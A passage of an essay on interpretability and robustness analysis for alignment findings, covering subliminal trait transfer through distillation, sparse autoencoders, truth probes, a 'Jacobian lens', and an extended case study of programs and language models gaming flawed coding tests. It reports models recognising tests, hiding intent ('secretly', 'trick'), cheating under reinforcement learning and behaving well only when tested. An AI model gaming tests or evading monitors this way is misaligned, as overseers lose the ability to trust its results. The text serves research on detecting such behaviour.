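For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its trait score is a + b, and it has an unrelated output equal to a. Teacher and student both start with a = b = 0, and training the teacher to have the trait moves both its weights to 1. The student is trained only to match the teacher's unrelated output, which raises its a to 1, so its trait score rises from 0 to 1. A student that started with a = 3 and b = 0 would lower a to 1 to match the same output, so its trait score would fall from 3 to 1.

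Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns from labelled images, using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The students had never trained on a digit, but they classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

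The theorem covers a single step, but training takes many. Kitkana and Arora therefore checked each step and found that about 78% of them pointed slightly towards better digit classification. The average overlap with that direction was a cosine of only 0.0075. When they removed this overlap from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, even though the students matched the meaningless outputs just as well, so the overlap must have caused the learning.

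*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to the layers that both sets of outputs share. Training one set changes those layers, which changes the other set. The paper also shows that a student can learn less from the teacher when it copies fewer outputs.

This explanation applies to any model whose outputs change smoothly with its weights, including models that don't process text or use attention. A search that makes small random changes to the weights and keeps those that make the model match the teacher better should have the same tendency on average. The explanation doesn't cover GenProg, because a small edit to a program can change its output completely.

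### Transfer between different language models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between language models that started from different weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo reported some in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They trained many students on a biased teacher's numbers and compared them with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students were more likely than any control to name the teacher's favourite animal, and how far those students exceeded their own controls.

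| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but transfer was usually far weaker without them. Pythia and OLMo are both transformers, so the last row doesn't test a fundamentally different design. When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, teacher-student pairs that shared a starting model had no consistent advantage.

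The theorem can't explain transfer between models with unrelated weights, so that transfer must happen some other way. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) attributes transfer in Pythia to how a model arranges its output tokens relative to each other, an arrangement that separate training runs come to share. In all eight of its comparisons, students that shared the teacher's starting weights gained no more than students that didn't.

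Subliminal learning seems to work differently in the digit classifier than in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes it in language models to a constant shift in their internal activity. But when the researchers allowed only constant shifts in the digit classifier, the student's accuracy stayed near 10%.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, claim that the effect depends on LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. In their experiments, transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The title is too broad, since Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia while training all the weights, and the digit classifier doesn't use LoRA either. But Nief and colleagues show that the effect can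 be fragile. One student named wolves 9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50% of the time when its opening instructions matched those used in training, and 13% of the time without them.

More data can make transfer between model families stronger. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen model to identify as another model, removed every mention of that model's name from the outputs, and trained Google's Gemma on them. For all five identities they tried, the assigned identity became Gemma's top choice. Using a different model as the student is therefore an unreliable safeguard.

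### More features than dimensions

A layer of a network represents its input as a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as being in French. Networks often seem to represent a feature as a direction in this space, with points further along the direction having more of the feature.

At most N directions can be perpendicular in N dimensions. *Superposition* means storing more than N features by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features can share a flat plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The active features add up to a point, and we read each feature by measuring how far that point lies along its direction. Suppose every active feature has strength 1. If only the first is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero recovers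 the correct strengths. If the first two are active, they each read 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is zero, so superposition works only when few features are active at once.

There is a limit on how small the overlaps can be. For M directions of length 1 in N dimensions,

average squared overlap ≥ (M − N) / (N(M − 1)).

With three directions in two dimensions, the lower limit on the average squared overlap is 0.25, which overlaps of −0.5 meet exactly. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap must be at least 0.03. If the errors have random signs, ten active features disturb each reading by about 0.1, and a thousand disturb it by nearly as much as the signal.

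This geometric result holds for any code that stores features as directions and reads them this way, whether in a brain, a network or a hand-designed device. It doesn't establish that any system uses such a code. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) looked for one in small networks that had to pass many features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that when the features were active less often, these networks packed more of them into nearly perpendicular directions, which caused some interference.

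The networks could have dropped the extra features instead, so their use of superposition is an experimental finding about training and doesn't follow from the geometry. It is a further hypothesis that large language models do the same. We should expect superposition to recur in systems that have limited room and many useful features, few of which are active at a time. A program doesn't need superposition if it keeps each fact in its own variable and can create more variables.

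*Sparse autoencoders* try to undo superposition. They are small networks that researchers train on the activity of a larger one. An autoencoder turns each activity vector x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and rebuilds an approximation x̂ from it. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of z),

where the entries can't be negative and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each entry and try to name the feature.

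Sparse autoencoders need records of a system's internal activity, and features that are rarely active and add together. They don't need the transformer's attention mechanism. Other kinds of AI may also have rarely active features, because a system that knows a lot uses little of its knowledge at any moment, but those features might not add together so simply. An autoencoder can also find a simple description of the activity that the system doesn't use, so researchers have to change a feature and check whether behaviour changes as expected.

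### Mechanisms built from attention

An attention head gives each earlier token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Some of the best-understood mechanisms in language models depend on these details.

Suppose a text mentions "Zelda Quint" and later repeats "Zelda". One attention head has already recorded, at each position, the token before it, so the position of "Quint" holds a record of "Zelda". At the second "Zelda", another head, called an *induction head*, attends to the position with that record and copies "Quint" into the prediction. This lets a model continue a pattern that never appeared in its training data.

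This behaviour helps any text predictor, because names and phrases often recur, but the mechanism is less general. *Recurrent* models, such as Mamba and RWKV, carry forward a *state* of fixed size, which they update as they read, instead of looking back at earlier tokens. They have to store the pair before it is clear whether it will be needed. A state of a million bits can't exactly record more than about 64,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, since each carries about 15.6 bits. A transformer's record of the text grows as it reads, so a transformer doesn't have this limit within the length of text it can process.

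An *attention sink* is a token, often the first in the text, that gets a lot of attention although it contains little useful information. The usual explanation is that an attention head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. If 1,000 tokens have equal scores, the head mixes in a little of every token. If the first token's score is 10 higher than the others, it gets about 96% of the weight, because weights are proportional to the exponential of the score. The head then adds almost nothing if the first token contributes little.

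On this explanation, a head that could give all its tokens a weight of zero would have less need for a sink. But *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studies what it calls a "state sink" in Mamba-2, a model built around a recurrent state. If that sink serves the same purpose, models in general may need a way to do nothing, and the rule about weights would explain only how transformers do it.

### Testing interpretability methods on recurrent models

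Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three methods on recurrent language models. The first was *steering*, which adds a direction to a model's activity to make a behaviour more or less likely. They calculated each direction from the average difference in activity between examples with and without the behaviour. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, steering changed the probability of expressing a survival instinct by at most 0.15. In a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, the largest effect was 0.2, for making up facts.

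One of the behaviours was refusal, which researchers have found is closely associated with a single direction in several chat transformers. Steering had little or no effect on refusal in either smaller model. Among larger models, it had less effect in RWKV than in the transformer Llama 2. These results are weak evidence about whether recurrent models have a refusal direction, since steering for refusal also failed in one of the transformers. Finding such a direction in a new architecture would require a model that has learned to refuse and represents the distinction between refusing and complying in a roughly linear way.

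The second method, the *tuned lens*, turns the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. It worked in Mamba and RWKV much as it does in transformers, and the predictions improved with depth.

The third test is the most relevant to deception. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity, to identify the correct answer on easy questions with Alice. On hard questions with Bob, the probes typically ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a false one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both Mamba and the transformer therefore represented the correct answer while giving the wrong one.

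These tests left much unchanged, because Mamba, RWKV and transformers are all neural networks trained on text, and all pass information between layers through a *residual stream*, a running total to which each layer adds. Paulo and colleagues point out that the tuned lens depends on this shared feature. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a less optimistic assessment of methods that trace how information moves between tokens, because a recurrent model moves it by updating its state instead of through attention. Researchers would need new ways to trace cause and effect from one state update to the next.

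One comparison of circuits supports this distinction. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) scores the similarity of Mamba and transformer circuits at 0.78 for activity, 0.57 for structure and 0.23 for function. The scores measure different things, so their exact ratios mean little, but circuits with similar activity evidently don't always do the same job. We also don't know whether a fixed-size state changes which concepts a model learns. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) studies this question with sparse autoencoders.

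### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal directions associated with words that a model might say. A small change to the activity h at one layer affects the activity at the final layer. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts, and over the current and all later positions in each text, to get a matrix J. The scores

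W × norm(Jh)

then show which words h tends to make the model say, now or later. Here norm rescales the activity, and W is the model's own conversion from final activity to word scores. They call this method the *Jacobian lens*.

Only about 25 of these word directions are typically active at once. The *J-space* is the part of the model's activity that a combination of so few directions can express, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in any layer. Its effect on what the model reports is much larger than that share suggests. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 think of an item, such as a sport, and then replaced the item's representation with that of another in the same category. Changing only the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the rest of the representation.

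When a model breaks lines as described at the start, it can use its character count without the count entering the J-space. If it is told to count silently, it does represent the number there, as words such as "forty".

The lens could help with safety because it can reveal concepts that a model doesn't mention. During some tests, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, which suggests that the model recognized that it was being tested. In a model trained to write malicious code, "secretly" and "trick" appeared even when its answers looked ordinary. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough, because a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does.

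The lens requires outputs that respond smoothly to internal activity, but it doesn't require attention. Researchers could calculate it for Mamba, although reading one layer's activity might miss information held only in Mamba's state. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, and notes that a failure there could reveal something about the architecture. In a robot that produces only movements, the lens would find directions associated with movements, which would be harder for people to read.

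Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words have a special role because producing words is the only way these models act. They predict that a model which also generates images might develop a visual part of the J-space. If they are right, the verbal form of the J-space depends more on what the model outputs than on the transformer. It doesn't depend on preference tuning, since they also found it in a base model.

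*Diffusion language models* start with a text whose words are hidden or scrambled and fill them in over several rounds, often using a transformer in each round. Those that use a transformer could have induction heads and attention sinks, but their heads may also attend to later words. A probe or autoencoder trained on activity from one round might fail on the next. The Jacobian lens would have to average effects over later rounds as well as over other positions.

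### Whether different models converge

These methods would transfer more easily if different systems learned similar representations. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, and called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They argue that models trained on different data still learn about the same world, and that better models have fewer good ways to represent it. If the hypothesis is right, researchers might be able to translate a new system's activity into that of a model they already understand.

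In 2025, Jha and colleagues gave the idea strong support by translating text embeddings, the vectors that represent whole passages, between models without learning from matched pairs. A 2026 finding that separately trained Pythia models share an arrangement of tokens also supports it. The low score for function in the Mamba comparison counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, as does the finding in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) that hidden traits transfer much less between different models than within one.

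Similarity scores between networks can also be misleading. Suppose we record two networks' activity on 500 inputs, and each network's activity has 1,000 dimensions. Even if both sets of activity are random, we can almost always find a linear map that turns one exactly into the other. A good match is evidence that the networks are similar only if it holds for inputs we didn't use to find the map, or if it is much better than the match between unrelated networks.

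Even if the convergence is real, it may reflect how people write rather than a shared world, because all the language models in these comparisons learned from human text. Researchers could test this by comparing a language model with a system that learned about the same objects only from cameras and touch. Two systems could also represent objects similarly but have different goals, because a description of the world doesn't determine what to do in it.

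### Results, methods and questions

A finding about one model's internals, a method for making such findings and the question behind them last for different lengths of time.

| Topic | Result | Method | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | This direction tracks refusal in this model | Compare activity across behaviours | How does the system distinguish requests it refuses? |
| Sparse autoencoders | This entry responds to French text | Find a code with few active entries | Which properties of its input does the system represent? |
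| J-space | "Trick" was active on this prompt | Average the effects of activity on later outputs | What has the system worked out but not reported? |
| Truth probes | This probe finds correct answers in this copy of Mamba | Train a classifier where people know the answers | Does the system represent that its answer is false? |

A result may not hold even after another training run of the same design, since the feature can lie in a different direction in the new network. A method remains usable as long as the system meets its requirements. Steering and probes need internal activity that researchers can record and that represents the property simply enough, and the Jacobian lens also needs smooth outputs. A planner that stores its beliefs as sentences in a database meets none of these requirements, but researchers could read the database directly.

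Researchers can ask of any of these systems whether it represents that it is deceiving someone. The Alice and Bob experiment only partly resolves this question. Its probes show that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, but deception also requires that the system represent what the listener will believe and give the false answer in order to produce that belief. Researchers would need different tools to test for this in a transformer, a recurrent model or a planner, but in each case they would need to change the system's representation of the listener's beliefs and see whether its answer changes.

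## Testing whether a finding holds beyond one kind of system

A finding from one system may have a general cause, or it may come from a peculiarity of that system. Population biologists have the same problem with mathematical models, since every manageable model makes simplifying assumptions they know to be false. *Robustness analysis* means checking whether a result still holds when those assumptions change.

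### Agreement among false models

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed studying one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If the models all lead to a similar result, that result probably comes from the shared assumption rather than the simplifications.

One of his examples was the claim that species evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. He derived it from a model with only two environments and from another with a continuous range of them. Both ignored genetics, so he also derived it from a third model, in which a single gene with two variants determines how well an organism does in each environment.

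In 2006 the philosopher Michael Weisberg described the outcome of such an analysis as a conditional statement: if a certain structure is present and nothing else interferes, a certain result follows. He and Kenneth Reisman later applied the method to the *Volterra principle*, which is also a main example in Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). According to this principle, a poison that kills both predators and prey leaves more prey and fewer predators. In the simplest model, with V prey and P predators,

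- change in prey = rV − aVP;
- change in predators = abVP − mP.

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b the number of new predators that each catch supports. Both populations hold steady when the number of prey is V = m/(ab) and the number of predators is P = r/a. If r = 1, m = 0.5 and a = b = 0.1, there are 50 prey and 10 predators. A poison that kills a further 0.1 of each population per unit of time changes the steady populations to 60 prey and 9 predators.

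The model falsely assumes that prey would multiply without limit if nothing ate them. If we add a limit of 200, the poison still raises the prey from 50 to 60 and lowers the predators from 7.5 to 6. The false assumption therefore affects the exact numbers but not the direction of the change.

### Errors that the models share

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that a result isn't true just because several false models imply it. The models also share an assumption by design, so they aren't independent. If that assumption is false, they may all make the same error.

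In an example from Levins's 1966 paper, two quite different models imply that species with a higher growth rate have smaller average populations. But both models share an assumption nobody meant to make, that a higher growth rate also makes a population crash faster when it is too large. Adding some extra predation to the simpler model can reverse the result.

*A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins, 1993) separates each model into a core, C, and a variable part, V₁, V₂ and so on. Suppose C implies a result R when combined with any one of the variable parts. If the variable parts cover every possibility, then C alone implies R. Otherwise, our confidence that it does should depend on how wide a range they span. We still need observation to establish that C is true of the world.

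Levins's reply answers the objection for claims about what follows from C, but not for claims about the world. The same limit applies to theorems about AI. Several models might all imply that optimizing an incomplete objective ruins whatever it omits, but if they all assume that everything of value competes for resources, we still have to check whether that assumption holds for a particular system.

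Independence matters just as much for experiments. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) shows that if each of n methods has a probability p of misleading us, and they fail independently, the chance that all mislead us is pⁿ. With three methods and p = 30%, that is 2.7%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a flaw that makes all three mislead us, and otherwise each fails independently with probability 12.5%. Each method still misleads us 30% of the time, but all three now do so together about 20% of the time. Wimsatt therefore requires at least partial independence.

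*Derivational Robustness and Independence* argues that agreement can raise confidence a little without full independence, but that high confidence requires showing that the result doesn't depend on any of the false assumptions.

### Tests that rule out a rival explanation

Schupbach argues that statistical independence is the wrong standard for many scientific cases. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water. He first thought the motion was peculiar to that plant, whose pollen was unusually large and cylindrical, but pollen from other plants moved too. A vital force in living matter might have caused the motion, but powdered minerals also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. In 1905 Einstein explained it by the movement of the liquid's molecules.

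Brown's experiments were far from independent. Most used the same liquid and the same way of suspending the particles, so a flaw in either could have misled him every time. They were still informative because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. In Schupbach's general account, a new test is informative when the result is very likely to appear again under the favoured explanation and very unlikely to under a remaining rival.

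Suppose we give the favoured explanation a probability of 40%, a known rival 40%, and everything we haven't thought of 20%. A test that eliminates the rival raises the favoured explanation's probability to at least 40/60, or 67%. The probability rises no higher than that if the explanations we haven't thought of predict the new result just as well.

On this view, a test on a similar system can be more useful than a test on a very different one. Suppose a transformer cheats on tests, and we suspect that it learned to cheat from human text. Testing a recurrent model trained on the same text wouldn't help us check this suspicion, because that model could have learned to cheat from the text too. Testing a second transformer trained without any text about cheating would help, even though it differs much less from the first.

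Failures to replicate are also informative, and *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) counts them among the uses of the method. Biologists once saw bag-shaped structures called mesosomes in electron microscope images of bacteria. Schupbach describes how they concluded that the structures weren't real after finding that their presence depended on how the sample was prepared.

Schupbach thinks his account covers mathematical models as well as experiments. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) argues that it has limits when applied to models. This matters for AI because much of the evidence about optimization in general consists of theorems. Removing an assumption from a proof can show that the conclusion doesn't need it, but removing a component from a real system also tests for causes the proof left out.

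### How much a replication should change our minds

Suppose we think it equally likely that a finding is general and that it is an artifact of one kind of AI. If it is general, an attempt to replicate it will succeed with probability 0.9, since even good experiments sometimes fail. By Bayes' rule,

probability that the finding is general, given success = 0.9 / (0.9 + q),

where q is the probability that an artifact would also replicate. If we test a system from a distant paradigm, we might put q at 0.3. In a sibling, such as another transformer trained on similar text, it might be 0.8.

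| System tested | Chance of success if general | Chance of success if an artifact | Probability of being general after success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant paradigm | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Sibling model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

Easy tests on sibling models are worth running early because a failure there is fairly strong evidence that a finding isn't general, although a success is only weak evidence that it is. Even if each success gave independent evidence, it would take ten to raise the probability that the finding is general above 0.75. In practice, later successes add less evidence. An artifact that appears in one sibling will probably appear in the next, so those successes are nearly certain whether or not the finding is general. Two successes in distant paradigms that don't share a flaw would raise the probability to 0.9.

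The values of q here are only illustrations. To estimate q for a real experiment, researchers have to say which artifacts they suspect and whether the new system could have them too.

### A procedure for AI findings

These ideas suggest five steps for testing whether an alignment finding is general.

1. *Write down the premises.* State the finding as a conditional, with everything its explanation uses. List the rival explanations too, because they determine which tests are worth running.
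2. *Find or build a case where one premise fails.* If the finding persists, that premise wasn't necessary. If it disappears, the premise may be doing the work.
3. *Vary the optimizer, the model type, the data and the evaluator one at a time.* When several change together and the finding disappears, nobody can tell which change was responsible.
4. *Include a case where the explanation predicts no effect.* An effect there must have another cause, which may also be at work in the main experiment.
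5. *Report rates.* Give the number of runs in which the effect appeared and the number in which it could have appeared.

Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that substitute for one another. Suppose a model will cheat if it has either read about cheating or earned reward for it. It will still cheat if researchers remove only the text or only the reward, and if they stop there, they will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Four factors with two versions each give 16 combinations, and changing one factor at a time covers only five of them, so researchers should also change pairs of the factors they most suspect.

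### Gaming a coding test, step by step

Take the claim that selecting programs by a flawed test leads to gaming. The explanation has three premises:

- something selects programs by their test results;
- the test passes some programs that don't do the task;
- the search produces such programs often enough, compared with correct ones, for some of them to be selected.

Suppose 10% of the programs a search produces are correct, 5% game the test by passing without doing the task, and the rest fail. Choosing at random among the programs that pass raises the share that game the test from 5% to 33%. It also raises the share of correct programs from 10% to 67%, so more gaming needn't mean a worse result overall. If 10% are still correct but only one in 1,000 games the test, the share that game it rises to only about 1%.

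The explanation doesn't mention neural networks, human text or reinforcement learning. But language models might game coding tests because their training text describes programmers who do, because one training method encourages it, or because they picked up the habit in earlier training. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, a language model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Starting from that experiment, the table shows what earlier results add when one part of the setup changes, and what evidence is still missing.

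| What changes | Existing result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | With evolutionary selection, AdaEvolve's best program scheduled 3 of 300 transactions | Reinforcement learning with the same flawed evaluator |
| Model type | GenProg, which has no neural network, produced a program that returned an empty list | A rate for GenProg, and a language model given the same tests |
| Training data | In OpenAI's test, extra documents about aligned or misaligned AIs made no significant difference on tasks that included cheatable programming problems | A model trained without text about cheating on tests |
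| Evaluator | After people corrected its tests, GenProg eventually produced working programs | Rates for one language model trained on a flawed test and on a corrected one |
| No selection, so no increase predicted | On one count, all fifty cache rules misreported their memory use | Programs from the same source before any selection |

GenProg is the most useful of these examples for ruling out other explanations. It produced a program that gamed its test by returning an empty list, which shows that gaming requires neither a neural network nor behavior learned from training text.

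Human text may still play a part when a language model games a test. Schupbach points out that two explanations can be consistent and still compete for the same evidence, because once one accounts for a result, the result gives us no further reason to believe the other. The flawed test and the human text compete in this way. GenProg shows that a flawed test can be enough to produce gaming, but a language model might also cheat more readily because of what it has read. The model missing from the training-data row would help separate the two explanations. It would be hard to build because filters miss some of the relevant text, and removing text about testing might also make the model worse at programming.

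The cache rules show why the last row is necessary. If all fifty rules had the fault before selection, an experimenter who looked only at the winning rule would have wrongly attributed the fault to selection.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often a system exploits a loophole. None of the ten cache rules written with better tools exploited the memory loophole, but even if the true rate were 26%, a sample of ten would contain no exploits 5% of the time. Researchers would need about 430 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate from 5% to 10%.

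One experiment could fill most of the gaps. Researchers would take a set of programming problems and write two tests for each, a flawed one that the search uses and a thorough one that it doesn't. The share of programs that pass the first test and fail the second measures gaming. The programs would come from three sources: random mutation, a language model trained on ordinary text, and a similar model trained without text about cheating. For each source, they would measure gaming with and without selection, and with the flawed test and a corrected version, for 12 conditions in total. They would also need to check a sample of the programs by hand, because the thorough test is a proxy too.

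If the explanation is right, selection on the flawed test should increase gaming for all three sources, and selection on the corrected test should not. If gaming increases only for the model trained on ordinary text, even though the other two sources also produce some programs that could game the test, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. If random mutation never produces a program that passes without doing the task, the third premise fails, so the result for that source is not evidence about selection either way.

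### Do present systems tell us about later ones?

Researchers can't run this procedure on a system that doesn't exist yet. Thane Ruthenis argues in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) that experiments on today's models are therefore a poor guide to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Warnings about AGI concern systems that model the world and plan how to change it, as people do, while the experiments study whatever current training produces. Both are called "AI", but so are the hand-written opponents in a video game from 2000, and nobody would study those to learn which algorithms a language model uses. Ruthenis thinks anyone who relies on the claim that today's models and AGI are the same kind of system has to defend it.

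He accepts much of the evidence that language models don't secretly plot. But he thinks they are both safe and limited because they don't search for actions that would bring about some outcome in the world. Developers want to remove that limit, and if they succeed, they will also remove the safety. He imagines a developer who correctly concludes that language models are safe, later makes what looks like a small change to the design, and never checks whether the old conclusion still holds.

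The argument is strongest against reassurance drawn from the absence of a problem. "Language models have not schemed against us" supports a prediction about a new system only if we know what prevented scheming and the new system shares that feature. A critical review published beneath the essay agrees. The theories that predict catastrophe from later AI also predict that present systems will behave fairly well, because they don't yet pursue complex goals in situations that nobody can rehearse and where one mistake would be catastrophic. By Bayes' rule, if both sides expected today's good behaviour with probability 0.9, observing it doesn't change the odds between their theories.

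The argument is much weaker against findings whose premises don't mention language models. Ruthenis is right about algorithms, which are the subject of the video-game comparison. But GenProg has almost nothing in common with a language model internally, yet its empty list gave people who knew about it good reason to expect that language models would game coding tests, as they later did.

Ruthenis's own case also depends on applying findings from one kind of system to another. His evidence that powerful planners would fight over small differences in values comes from human history, including religious persecution and colonization. He considers humans the right comparison because the AI he worries about is, by definition, like us in its ability to plan. But people also evolved as competitors for food, status and mates, which may explain some of their viciousness. By his own standard, someone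 has to show that the ability to plan is enough to cause such fights.

He also predicted that language models would remain safe from this kind of danger even if developers made them a thousand times larger, as long as training stayed the same. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against this. He could answer that training had changed, since developers now use far more reinforcement learning. But the review objects that it was never clear how much further training a system could have and still count as a language model in his sense. It also argues that a system might learn to pursue goals by predicting text that records people's decisions. If either reinforcement learning or text prediction leads to planning, present systems provide more relevant data than he allows.

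Other researchers reply that much of the work on language models would still be useful if a different kind of AI replaced them, such as systems that learn mainly by adding to a memory, hybrids of neural networks and hand-written rules, or agents that learn to act before they learn much about the world. Any evaluation that looks only at behaviour could run on these systems with little or no change. Researchers could give a new system the same exploitable programming tasks and see whether it cheats and whether the cheating spreads. They could also deliberately give it a hidden goal and test whether auditors find it. Work on readable reasoning would be harder to reuse, and methods for looking inside networks would carry over only in part.

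Language models may also help to build, test and supervise whatever replaces them. If so, it matters whether those models are trustworthy, even if no finding about them holds for the new system. The drawback is that more reliable models would also speed up the development of the new systems.

The reply supports less than it may seem to, because researchers who rerun an experiment on a new system reuse only the method and have to find the result again. Reusing the method can save time, since designing a good experiment can take years and repeating it may take days, but it doesn't show that the old result was general. Rerunning the experiment also requires a system that researchers can train to do particular things and that isn't too capable to test safely. And it doesn't help Ruthenis's careless developer, who sees no reason to repeat the tests. Writing down the premises would help, because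 the developer could then check whether the change to the design affects any of them.

The main difficulty in testting a finding on a new kind of system is that the test may no longer measure what it used to measure. Suppose a test flags 90% of unsafe language models and 10% of safe ones. If a model has a 50% chance of being unsafe before the test, passing lowers that chance to 10%. Now suppose unsafe systems of a new kind are harder to detect, so the test flags only 30% of them, while still flagging 10% of safe ones. Passing then lowers the chance only to about 44%, even though the questions and scoring are the same.

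Researchers can check for this by training the fault into some copies of the new system and measuring how many the test detects. They would also test copies without the fault to measure how often it flags them by mistake. These checks reveal a test that has stopped working altogether, but a fault added on purpose may be easier to detect than one that develops during ordinary training. A system that recognizes tests might also behave well only during them. Ofria's self-copying programs did this even though they could not recognize tests.
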